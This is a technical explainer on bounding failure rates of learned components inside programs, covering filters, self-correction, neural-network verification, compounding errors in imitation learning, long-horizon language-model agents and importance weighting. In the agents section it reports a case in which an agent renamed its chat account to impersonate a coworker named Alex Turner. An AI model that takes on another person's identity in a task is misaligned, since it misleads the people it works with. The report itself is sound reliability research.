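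When a program applies one construct to the output of another, their maximum ratios multiply. Picking one of 100 frames that have already passed the 2% filter allows a ratio of 100 × 50 = 5,000. With ε = 0.1%, the resulting bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Searching for the best input

A program can also construct the input directly. An engineer might let an optimiser adjust the shape of a wing in small steps until the lift predicted by a learned model stops rising. The optimiser may always end at the same shape. If P is a continuous distribution over shapes, that shape has probability zero under P, so the ratio is infinite and the certificate can hold even if the model fails on that shape every time.

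Even random search weakens the guarantee quickly. If the model fails on 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 random candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. After N tests without a failure, ε is about 4.6/N, so the bound on the probability of failure when the program picks one of n candidates is about 4.6n/N. To keep this bound below 1%, N must be at least about 460n.

An optimiser can find failures that random draws almost never contain. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues recall the discovery that changes too small for people to notice can make accurate image classifiers output very different labels. A search guided by a network's score can exploit this sensitivity. Restricting the search to a fixed number of random candidates makes it somewhat less powerful but keeps the ratio finite.

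### Preprocessing

Code that applies the same transformation to every input can weaken a certificate as much as a search can. Suppose a program converts colour frames to grey and stores the same value in the red, green and blue channels. If the testers used raw colour images, the three channels almost never matched at every pixel in their tests, so the divergence bounds are as useless here as they are for the stuck pixel.

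Even a transformation that leaves the set of possible inputs unchanged can make the density ratio unbounded. Suppose a component's only input is a brightness between 0 and 1, uniformly distributed under P, and the program squares it to correct for the display. Squaring concentrates the values near zero, where the density ratio, 1/(2√x), grows without limit. Of all the sets of inputs with probability ε under P, the interval from 0 to ε becomes the most likely after squaring, with probability √ε. A certified bound of 0.1% therefore rises to 3.2%.

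Testers can fix this by passing the test images through the same code. The test images then follow the transformed distribution, so the ratio is 1. Testers should compare the outputs with the correct answers for the original scenes, because preprocessing can remove information. If a crop removes a pedestrian, "clear" is correct for the cropped image but wrong for the road. The resulting certificate covers the preprocessing and the classifier together, so a new version of an image-resizing library voids it, as retraining would.

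### Randomising the calls

For some functions, a program can make sure that the component receives only inputs from P, whatever input the program itself receives. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, introduced this technique, called self-correction. Suppose f is a linear function on the integers modulo m, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and a component C computes f incorrectly on at most a fraction ε of these integers. To find f(x), the program draws r uniformly at random and returns

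C(x + r) − C(r).

If m = 10 and x = 3, x + r takes each digit exactly once as r runs through the ten digits. The same holds for every x, so x + r is uniform and the certificate for uniform inputs applies to both calls. The result can be wrong only if at least one call fails, so the probability that it is wrong is at most 2ε, or 0.2%, even though the calls depend on each other.

This bound holds for every x separately, including those on which C always fails. The certificate averages over inputs, but the self-corrector's failure probability is over the program's own random choice of r. The program can therefore reduce this probability by repeating the calculation with fresh values of r. A majority vote over three results takes six calls to C and is wrong only if at least two results are wrong, which has probability at most about 3 × 0.002², or 1.2 × 10^-5. With five results and ten calls,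 the bound falls to 8 × 10^-8. Repetition does not change δ, the chance that the certificate is false.

Self-correction also works with poor components. Warmbrand (2003) gives the example of a program that is wrong on one input in five in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. Each round then fails with probability at most 2/5, so the majority answer over enough rounds is almost certainly right. For modular multiplication, the self-corrector splits both factors at random and makes four calls per round. If the component is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, 166 rounds reduce the failure probability to one in a million.

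Testers can use the same structure to get a certificate without knowing any correct answers. They draw two random inputs and check whether C(x₁) + C(x₂) equals C(x₁ + x₂). A component that always returns zero would pass this test, so they also check that the output changes by the right amount when the input increases by one. For modular multiplication, Warmbrand gives a test that rejects, at a chosen confidence level, any component with an error rate of 1/16 or more. At 99% confidence, the test takes about 7,000 rounds, and a component that passes is accurate enough for the self-corrector.

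Functions that a program can compute from calls on random inputs are called random self-reducible, and *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) notes that they all have self-correctors. In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Erata, Paradise and colleagues give a formal definition that requires each call's input to be uniform on its own but lets the calls depend on one another. They cite Richard Lipton's result for polynomials of degree d over a finite field with more than d + 1 elements. The program calls C on x + r, x + 2r, ..., x + (d + 1)r. The correct answers form a polynomial of degree at most d in the multiplier of r, so d + 1 of them determine it, and its value at multiplier 0 is f(x). The program fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε.

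Most learned tasks have no such equation. For the obstacle classifier, the program would have to add a random image to the camera frame, with each pixel wrapping around at its maximum value. Both calls would then receive pure static, which has no correct label, and no formula could recover the frame's label from the two outputs. Random self-reducibility would also mean that a program could handle any hard input by calling the component on typical ones. Driving and medical diagnosis contain rare cases that are much harder than typical ones, and correct answers on the typical cases don't determine the answers on the rare ones.

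Erata and colleagues built a tool that searches for such equations automatically, and its best version found them for 64 of the 80 functions in their benchmark. These functions are known formulas, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Even with an equation, real-valued inputs need care, because there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers. Suppose f is linear, x = 1 and r is uniform between −1,000 and 1,000. Then x + r falls outside this range in 0.05% of draws, which raises the bound from 0.2% to 0.25%. The component also needs a certificate for the whole range, even if the program only needs values near 1.

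A symmetry in P can let the program undo part of a filter's effect on the inputs. Suppose left and right bends are equally common and mirror images of each other under P, but a filter passes only left bends, so the ratio is 2. The program can mirror each frame with probability one half and, when it does, swap "left" and "right" in the classifier's output. The classifier's inputs then follow P again, and the bound returns from 0.2% to 0.1%. Mirroring doesn't correct for a filter that selects dark frames, because a mirrored dark frame is still dark.

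### Proofs that cover every input

If a component is proved correct on every input in a region R, its correctness there doesn't depend on the input distribution. Under any input distribution Q, the probability of failure is therefore at most the probability that an input falls outside R. The program can check whether an input lies in R before each call and use a fallback if it doesn't.

Such proofs exist for small networks with precise requirements. ACAS Xu, for example, is a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples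 in the other 47. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to settle and other runs never finished.

A verifier typically encloses the region in a simple geometric shape and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains every possible output. If this set contains no unacceptable output, the property is proved. Otherwise the property may be false, or the enclosure may be too loose. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a verifier that bounds each term of x − x separately gets the interval from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the interval to between −0.5 and 0.5, but doubles the work. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs or neurons split. The general problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is fast in all cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers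 for large networks therefore usually give up completeness, so they may fail to prove a true property.

Proofs about images are harder still, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Verifiers instead prove that a classifier's output stays correct when every pixel of a particular labelled image changes by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to make such proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly. For 66.04% of the images, a leading verifier could prove that the output stays correct under changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer, which would take about 35 days if run one after another.

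The 66.04% figure is also a statistic about the test distribution. A new photograph will almost never lie within 2/255 of a test image at every pixel, so the proofs don't cover it. If a filter has a maximum ratio of 2, the share of images without a proof could rise from 34% to 68%. The program could run the verifier on each new frame, but this might take many minutes and would only show that small changes don't alter the output, not that the output is correct.

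The approach is even less practical for larger models. The competition includes a benchmark with two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models. To make them verifiable at all, its designers limited them to three layers and 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For language models, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access may have to query every possible input in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token inputs. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a more structured set of inputs, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

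The verifiers are software and can be wrong. The competition's winning tool had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The fifth-placed tool includes a method for larger networks based on conformal prediction. This method gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so it again depends on a sampling distribution.

Proofs on small regions can be combined into a probabilistic bound that is easy to update when a program changes the input distribution. Mangal and colleagues model the source of inputs as a generator network g, which turns random numbers z into images, and pass these images to the network f. They divide the possible values of z into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that small changes to the resulting images cause only limited changes in f's output. Adding up the probabilities of the boxes with a proof gives a lower bound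 on how often f is stable, with no sampling error. If other code changes the distribution of z, adding up the new probabilities of those boxes updates the bound without repeating any proof. The bound depends on how well the generator matches the real inputs, and boxes without a proof carry no guarantee.

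## Is it enough to test on inputs from a run without errors?

Programs often pass the output of one learned component to another. For example, a detector draws a box around the car ahead, the program crops the image to that box, and a second model uses the crop to estimate the car's distance. Developers often test the second model on crops from hand-drawn boxes, but in the running program it receives crops from the detector's boxes. When the detector draws a wrong box, the crop may show a tree or half a lorry, and the tests provide no evidence of how the second model performs on such crops.

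These tests are still enough to bound the chance of any error. Suppose the detector draws a wrong box on 0.2% of frames, and the distance model would fail on 0.1% of frames if it always received the correct crop. If either answer is wrong, then the detector failed or the distance model failed on a correct crop, so at most 0.3% of frames have a wrong answer. The distance model's behavior on bad crops doesn't affect this bound, because those frames are already counted as detector failures.

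### Two runs that agree until the first failure

The same reasoning works for a program that calls learned components T times, even if each answer can change all later inputs. We compare the real run with an error-free run, in which components that always answer correctly replace the learned ones. We give both runs the same weather, sensor noise and random seeds, and people who react in the same way to the same events, so the runs can differ only because of the components' answers.

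Let F_t be the event that the learned component would give a wrong answer to the input of call t in the error-free run. The first call has the same input in both runs. If the learned component answers it correctly, both programs continue with the same answer, so the second call also has the same input, and so on until the first wrong answer. The real run therefore includes a failure exactly when at least one of the events F_1, ..., F_T occurs, and

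Pr(any failure in the real run) = Pr(F_1 or ... or F_T) ≤ ε_1 + ... + ε_T,

where ε_t is the probability of F_t, which testers can measure on error-free runs.

With 100 calls and a failure rate of 0.1% at each, the chance of any failure is at most 10%. This follows from the union bound, which some program logics build into their rules and which doesn't require the calls to be independent. If a dirty lens made every call fail in one run in a thousand, and no other run had failures, the chance would be only 0.1%. It reaches 10% when no error-free run contains more than one call that the component would fail.

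Cryptographers use this argument to compare two programs. Bellare and Rogaway's *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs* represents an attacker's surroundings as a program called a game. Two games are "identical-until-bad" if their code differs only in what happens after a flag named `bad` becomes true. The paper's fundamental lemma shows that the probability of an outcome differs between two such games by at most the probability that a run sets the flag. Both games set the flag with the same probability, so cryptographers can calculate it in whichever game is simpler. Shoup (2004) independently developed a similar technique in *Sequences of games*. For a program with learned components, a wrong answer from a component sets the flag, and the error-free run is the simpler game.

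The lemma also covers outcomes other than component failures. If a car with perfect components would collide in at most 0.01% of runs, the real car in the example collides in at most 10.01%.

To use the lemma, testers need inputs from error-free runs of the actual program. A filter such as `is_dark` still selects inputs in an error-free run, so a failure rate on general test images is not one of the ε_t. Testers also need correct answers while the program runs, which a simulator can supply because it stores every object's position. Recordings of a human driver are a less exact substitute, since the human may not drive as the program would with perfect components.

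The lemma still allows later calls to fail more often in real runs than in the tests. Call t has different inputs in the real and error-free runs only if an earlier call failed. If every call has failure rate ε, the total variation distance between call t's input distributions in the two runs is therefore at most (t − 1)ε. When ε is 0.1%, the additive bound allows call 100 to fail in up to 10% of real runs.

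### The cost of a failure

Suppose every step from the first failure onwards has a loss of 1. The chance that a run has any failure is at most Tε, and a run has T steps, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, this bound is 10.

If the failure rate is 0.1% at every call, the expected cost is lower, at about 5. A first failure at call t has a cost of T − t + 1, and the sum of these costs weighted by ε is εT(T + 1)/2. But ε is often an average over all calls, and a component that fails on 10% of first calls and never on later ones has the same average. A tenth of its runs then have a cost of 100 each, so the expected cost is the full 10.

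This calculation explains a result about imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound because the learner's actions affect the situations it meets later. The expert's run is the error-free run, and ε is how often the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps, the learner's expected total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

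*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the number of mistakes grows in this way. A predictor learns to continue a sequence from the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. This formula fits, for instance, a component that has to pass on a single bit and flips it with probability ε at each step. After one flip, every later output is wrong until another flip corrects it. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 when the component always receives the correct previous bit.

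### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger ("dataset aggregation") collects training data from situations that the learner itself gets into. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on a record of her actions. Then the learner drives, and the expert marks what she would have done in each situation. The algorithm adds these examples to the old ones, retrains the learner on all of them, and repeats. At the end it keeps the version that does best in validation.

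The guarantee depends on how well the expert could recover from a mistake. Suppose a single wrong action, followed by expert driving, adds at most u to the cost of the run. If we start with a run in which the expert takes every step and replace her with the learner one step at a time, each replacement adds at most u times the probability that the learner chooses a wrong action at that step. The total extra cost is therefore at most uTε. If u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 0.1%, that is at most 0.3 instead of 10.

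In this formula, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which may be higher than its error rate in the expert's situations. DAgger can make ε small only if some policy of the kind it trains does well on all the collected examples. The advantage also disappears if mistakes are irreversible. For example, if one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

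Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the learner trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data didn't show how to get unstuck.

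The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as an input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Most of the input is the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes cannot change.

Testers can collect data in the same way, by running the finished program and having an expert label the component's inputs. This samples directly from the call-site distribution and, unlike the error-free test, covers inputs after a failure. However, the program's mistakes have real consequences unless the test runs in a simulator. Retraining the component on the results invalidates the old test.

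### Counting failures per run

The quadratic bound starts from the failure rate per call, which doesn't show how failures are spread over runs. Foster, Block and Misra instead use the probability ρ that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). They prove that ρ is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, which is the equality in the error-free-run lemma. If the total payoff of a run lies between 0 and R, the learner's average payoff is at most Rρ below the expert's, however many steps the run has.

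They then show that a common way of training keeps ρ small. It uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner more heavily the less probability it assigned to the expert's action. With n recorded runs and a choice among K policies, the expected loss of payoff is at most

8R ln(2K/δ)/n

with confidence 1 − δ. For a million policies, 10,000 runs and 99% confidence, this is about 1.5% of R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. The earlier analysis of imitation learning had an additional factor of T.

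This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound is still the best possible if only the failure rate per call is known. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert never acts at random and that her policy is among the candidates. If the learner has separate parameters for each step, the logarithm of the number of candidates, ln K, grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. They prove that under the same assumptions, but with parameters shared across steps, no algorithm can improve on linear growth in general, even if it can question the expert as DAgger does. They note that questioning the expert may still help in practice, for example when no candidate matches the expert exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the run when they scaled payoffs to a fixed total.

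Testers can also count failures per run. Suppose a team can check about 4,600 answers and each run has 100 calls. It could check one randomly chosen call in each of 4,603 error-free runs. If it finds no failure, the average failure rate per call is at most 0.1%, so by the lemma the failure rate per run is at most 10%. It could instead check every call in 46 runs. If it finds no failure, the bound per run is 9.5%, nearly the same result from a hundredth of the runs. If it checked every call in 4,603 runs and found no failure, the bound per run would be 0.1%.

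### Answers that are only approximately right

The lemma's proof requires a correct answer to be identical in both runs. A detector's box almost never matches a hand-drawn box to the pixel, so testers accept any box that is close enough. The crops made from the two boxes then differ slightly even though the detector's box counts as correct.

Suppose testers accept a number as correct if it lies within η of the true value. Let d be the gap between the real and error-free runs, such as the distance between the car's positions. If each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and the new answer adds at most η, the gap after T steps is at most

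η(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1.1 and T = 100, this is about 138,000η. With a tolerance of one millimetre, the car could therefore end up 138 metres off course without a single failure. For L = 0.9, the gap stays below 10η, or one centimetre, however long the run lasts. For L = 1, the errors add up to 100η.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth for models that predict the next state of the world from their own previous prediction. New observations can limit this growth. If an exact measurement resets the gap to zero every ten steps, the gap stays below 16η even for L = 1.1. Measurements are seldom exact, though. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews methods that periodically return to observed evidence and finds none that eliminates the problem.

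The value of L must describe the program with the learned component in place. A system that corrects small disturbances when a perfect component controls it may amplify them when a learned component does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) demonstrates this with pairs of systems. Each system is stable both by itself and under its own expert's policy, but the other expert's policy would destabilise it. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. A learner that does nothing would keep either system stable but would copy the expert badly.

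They prove that for some such problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic learner in use grows at least in proportion to 1.05^T, up to a fixed ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 130. The result holds for every training algorithm that uses only recorded demonstrations.

A stricter definition of "correct" doesn't help. Simchowitz and colleagues consider learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never changes faster than its input. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the true value on average, but the probability that its answer is exactly right can be zero. If testers required exact answers, ε would then be 100% and the lemma would give no useful bound. For the same reason, the assumptions behind Foster and colleagues' result fail for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

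The exponential growth is a worst case, and some common robotics techniques avoid it in the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. One is to commit to a short sequence of actions, say eight, before observing the state again. In their simulations this reduced the error, as did diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. But they prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth.

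Testers can make the lemma exact again by choosing a different error-free run, in which a supervisor replaces the component's answer only when it is outside the tolerance. This run matches the real one until the first such answer, so the sum of failure rates again bounds the chance of any failure. However, the test inputs must now come from supervised runs of the component itself, and the engineers must show that the car stays safe under every drift that the tolerance allows.

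### Long runs of language-model agents

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads the history so far and chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. If developers test the agent's next action on histories without mistakes, they are testing on error-free runs.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs and used step-by-step labels for the software and computer-use tasks. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. These rates only roughly approximate the rates in runs with no errors so far, because a step before the correct one may have been wrong. For software runs of average length (28 steps), the lemma bounds the chance of any mistake at 84%. For computer-use runs of average length (33 steps), the bound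 is 175%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

If mistakes were independent, 43% of the 28-step software runs would have no mistakes, and this share would fall exponentially with the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats the independence model as a useful baseline rather than an established law. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, mistakes depended strongly on each other. After a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% of the time in computer use.

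Part of the reason may be that models make more mistakes when their context contains earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In its experiments, asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related experiments with a dictionary lookup and a running sum. Larger models were affected too, but letting the model reason before answering removed the effect. Accuracy per step also declined over the run, so tests on short histories may underestimate the failure rate at later calls.

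Mistakes can also persist in the agent's files. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent leaves a filter out of a database query and bases all later analysis on the faulty table. Each later step may be reasonable given that table, and the results may agree with each other but be wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

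The effect of a first mistake depends on whether the agent can recover. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of all runs with an identifiable first mistake. The figure was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose many errors, but only 19% in computer use. In Ross and colleagues' terms, u is smaller when the environment reveals a mistake in time for the agent to correct it.

Mistakes made early in a run have the most time to cause damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs to their causes. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in most of these no agent acted on it. A language model located the faults, and in 37 of the 88 runs where human annotators had labeled the decisive step, it placed the origin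 earlier than they did. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Nearly all the loss came after the mistake, as in the example behind the quadratic bound.

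Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. The failure in these runs built up gradually, much as small errors, each within tolerance, can add up to a large drift. Even a very small bound on the chance of a first clear mistake would not cover such runs.

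## Can existing test data be reweighted to the distribution inside the program?

Labelling new inputs from the running program takes time, and any edit to the upstream code can make the labels obsolete. A team that has already checked 4,603 images may prefer to reuse those results, giving more weight to inputs that are more common at the call site than in the test data and less weight to the rest. Unlike the worst-case bounds in the second section, this method takes account of which inputs the component failed on. But if the weights are very uneven, thousands of tests may provide only as much information as a few dozen.

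### Weighting each test

Because an input x is w(x) times as likely under Q as under P, Q(B) is the average of w · 1_B under P (the ratio bound in the second section uses the same fact). The team can estimate Q(B) by adding up the weights of the failed tests and dividing by N. This method, called importance weighting, gives the right answer on average if P can produce every failing input that Q can. Suppose the classifier fails on two of the 4,603 images, both dark. The filter `is_dark` gives dark images a weight of 100, so the estimated failure rate at the call site is 2 × 100/4,603, or 4.3%.

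The estimate has variance (E_P[w² · 1_B] − Q(B)²)/N. If failures are rare and unrelated to the weights, this is close to Q(B) · E_P[w²]/N, whereas N tests drawn directly from Q would give about Q(B)/N. The weighted tests are then as precise as

N / E_P[w²]

direct ones, a number called the effective sample size. The second moment E_P[w²] equals 1 + χ². For `is_dark` it is 1% × 100² = 100, so the effective sample size is 46, the number of dark images one would expect in the sample. For the lens that raises brightness by half a standard deviation, the second moment is only 1.28, and the 4,603 tests are worth about 3,600.

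Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the estimate into a guarantee. If w is at most M, then with confidence 1 − δ

Q(B) ≤ weighted failure rate + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3N) + √(2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ)/N).

The last term depends on N only through the effective sample size. The bound works better for components with moderate error rates than for very reliable ones. For example, if a filter passes 10% of images, M and the second moment are both 10. If no test failed, the formula gives a bound of 14.8% at 99% confidence, while multiplying the certificate by M gives 1%. A sharper version of the theorem accounts for the small variance of rare failures and lowers the bound to about 3.2%.

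When w has no maximum, Cortes and colleagues still prove a bound if its second moment is finite, but the error shrinks as N^(−3/8) instead of the faster N^(−1/2). If P and Q are both normal, the second moment is finite only when the standard deviation under P is more than 71% of that under Q. In their experiment with mixtures of normal distributions, a classifier trained on weighted data learned well when this ratio was 75%, but at 30% its error stayed close to one half even with 5,000 training points.

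A finite second moment is sufficient, but calculating the number of tests from the second moment often gives more than are needed. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number needed is roughly e^K, where K is the KL divergence between Q and P. If ln w typically varies by s around its mean under Q, the number is within a factor of about e^s of e^K, up to a constant in the exponent. For `is_dark`, e^K is 100 because one image in a hundred is dark.

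This is the requirement for a small absolute error. An estimate of a rare failure probability needs a small relative error, so K must be the divergence between P and the distribution of *failing* inputs under Q. In the running example, the failing images make up 0.05% of P, so e^K is 2,000. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the relative error to vanish, and shows that the expected number of failures in the test sample must grow without limit. A sample of 4,603 images is expected to contain 2.3 failures. One such sample in ten contains none, and its weighted estimate is zero whatever the weights.

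Test samples may also fail to show how badly weighting has gone wrong. Suppose brightness readings have mean zero under both distributions, but their standard deviation is 1 under P and 10 under Q. At the call site, 69% of readings are more than 4 units from zero, but three out of four test samples of this size contain no such reading. The variance computed from such a sample leaves out the largest weights, and Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using it to judge whether the estimate has converged. The average weight is a better check, since it should be near 1 and would be only about 0.3 here. A team that knows the weights only up to a constant factor has to rescale them to average 1, so it can't use this check.

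### Weighted conformal prediction

Prediction sets can use the same weights. The method comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Its split version, for a model that is already trained, works as follows:

1. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
2. Compute the weight w for each calibration input and for the new input.
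3. Divide each weight by the sum of all n + 1 weights, which gives every example a share.
4. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares from the lowest score upwards. The score at which the total reaches 1 − ε is the threshold.
5. If the total never reaches 1 − ε, because the new input's own share is too large, output the set of all possible answers.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary method. In the proof, we know the n + 1 examples but not which one is new. If all of them come from P, each is equally likely to be the new one. If the new one comes from Q, the probability that it is example i is proportional to w(x_i), so it equals the share in step 3. The new score therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε, averaged over the calibration sample and the new input. Multiplying all weights by a constant doesn't change these shares, so the ratio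 need only be known up to a constant factor.

Suppose a team has 999 calibration examples, wants 90% coverage and uses `is_dark`. If ten of the examples are dark, each of them and the new image gets a share of 1/11. The ten dark examples' shares add up to 90.9%, so the threshold is the largest of their scores. If only eight examples are dark, their shares add up to 88.9%, which is below 90%, so the interval must be infinitely wide. About a third of calibration samples produce an infinitely wide interval.

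Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, fitted a linear model to one quarter and calibrated on another. They then drew a shifted test set from the rest, using known exponential weights to favour some inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted test points but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Reweighting the calibration data with the true weights raised coverage on the shifted points to 90.8%. This coverage varied more from trial to trial than coverage without a shift, because the effective sample size was smaller.

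The guarantee requires Q to be fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the guarantee does not cover a Q that depends on the calibration data, as when an agent looks at that data before choosing its next inputs.

### Keeping a random subset of the tests

The guarantee of weighted conformal prediction is an average over calibration samples, while a certificate needs a separate confidence 1 − δ. Park and colleagues get one by rejection sampling, an old technique of John von Neumann's that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another:

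1. Find a number b that w never exceeds.
2. For each labelled example, draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the example if this number is at most w/b, and otherwise discard it.
4. Apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the failures among the kept examples. For prediction sets, use this bound to choose the threshold, as without a shift.

An input x appears in the sample and survives step 3 with probability P(x) · w(x)/b, which is Q(x)/b. The kept examples are therefore independent draws from Q, and the exact binomial formula applies. On average, N/b examples remain. The team must make the random draws only once, because repeating them until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

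With b = 10, about 460 of the 4,603 tests remain. If none of them failed, the bound is 1 − 0.01^(1/460), or 1.0%. Multiplying ε by the maximum ratio gives the same result without random draws or weights. When every test has passed, no method can use weights to improve this bound much, because a component that fails on 0.1% of inputs under P, all of them with w = 10, has a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 tests and fails on 1% of the inputs at the call site.

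Reweighting can give a better bound when some tests have failed, because it takes into account which inputs failed. Suppose 46 tests failed, so that ε is about 1.4%, and the program passes on only images taken at dusk, which make up 10% of P. Without reweighting, the bound is ten times ε, or 14%. If all 46 failures were in daylight, rejection sampling discards them with the other daylight images and leaves about 460 tests without a failure, which gives a bound of 1%. If all the failures were at dusk, the bound is still about 14%. Reweighting nearly always helps with prediction sets, because a useful threshold lets some calibration examples fail.

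Rejection sampling wastes data when w is high on only a few inputs. Suppose a program raises the share of dark images from 1% to 10%, so w is 10 on dark images and 0.91 on all others. Rejection sampling still keeps only 460 tests, but the weighted estimate has an effective sample size of about 2,500. If the component fails on 1% of both dark and other images, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points with weighting and 0.46 with rejection sampling.

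If the ratio has no maximum, the team can cap the weights and count everything above the cap as a failure. With the lens and a cap of 5, about 920 tests remain, and the part of Q above the cap has probability 0.02%. If no test failed, the bound is 0.52%, the same as the mixed bound in the second section.

### Ratios that the code defines

For many programs, the weights don't need to be estimated statistically. A filter's ratio is zero on the inputs it rejects and constant on those it accepts, and the constant cancels in both algorithms. To apply rejection sampling, the team runs the filter on its stored test images and keeps those that pass. This also works for a randomized filter, because rerunning it accepts each image with the right probability.

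If the program picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, the density ratio between chosen and ordinary candidates is n F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of ordinary candidates with lower scores. The team can estimate F from unlabelled candidates. For n = 100, the ratio's second moment is n²/(2n − 1), or about 50, so the 4,603 tests on ordinary grasps are about as informative as 92 tests on chosen ones. That is twice the number of tests that rejection sampling would keep.

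Known weights can also correct some shifts that are not covariate shifts. The radar check in the first section made obstacles more common for a given foggy image, which no weight on images alone can correct. If the team stored the radar readings with the images, it can replay the check. Otherwise, it can use the radar's known echo rates, which are 90% for obstacles and 5% for empty roads, whatever the image looks like. Weights proportional to 0.9 for images with an obstacle and 0.05 for the others give the correct failure rate of 67%. Statisticians call this kind of change label shift, and Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with the matching version of weighted conformal prediction.

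Policies that choose actions at random also define weights. Suppose logs from an old policy record the situation x, the action a and the outcome. If a component predicts the outcome from both x and a, the ratio for a new policy is

w(x, a) = (probability that the new policy picks a in x) / (probability that the old policy did).

If the old policy braked in 10% of cases and the new one brakes in 90%, each logged case with braking has weight 9 and every other case has weight 1/9. The second moment of the weights is about 8.1. If the old policy had never braked, the weight for braking would be infinite.

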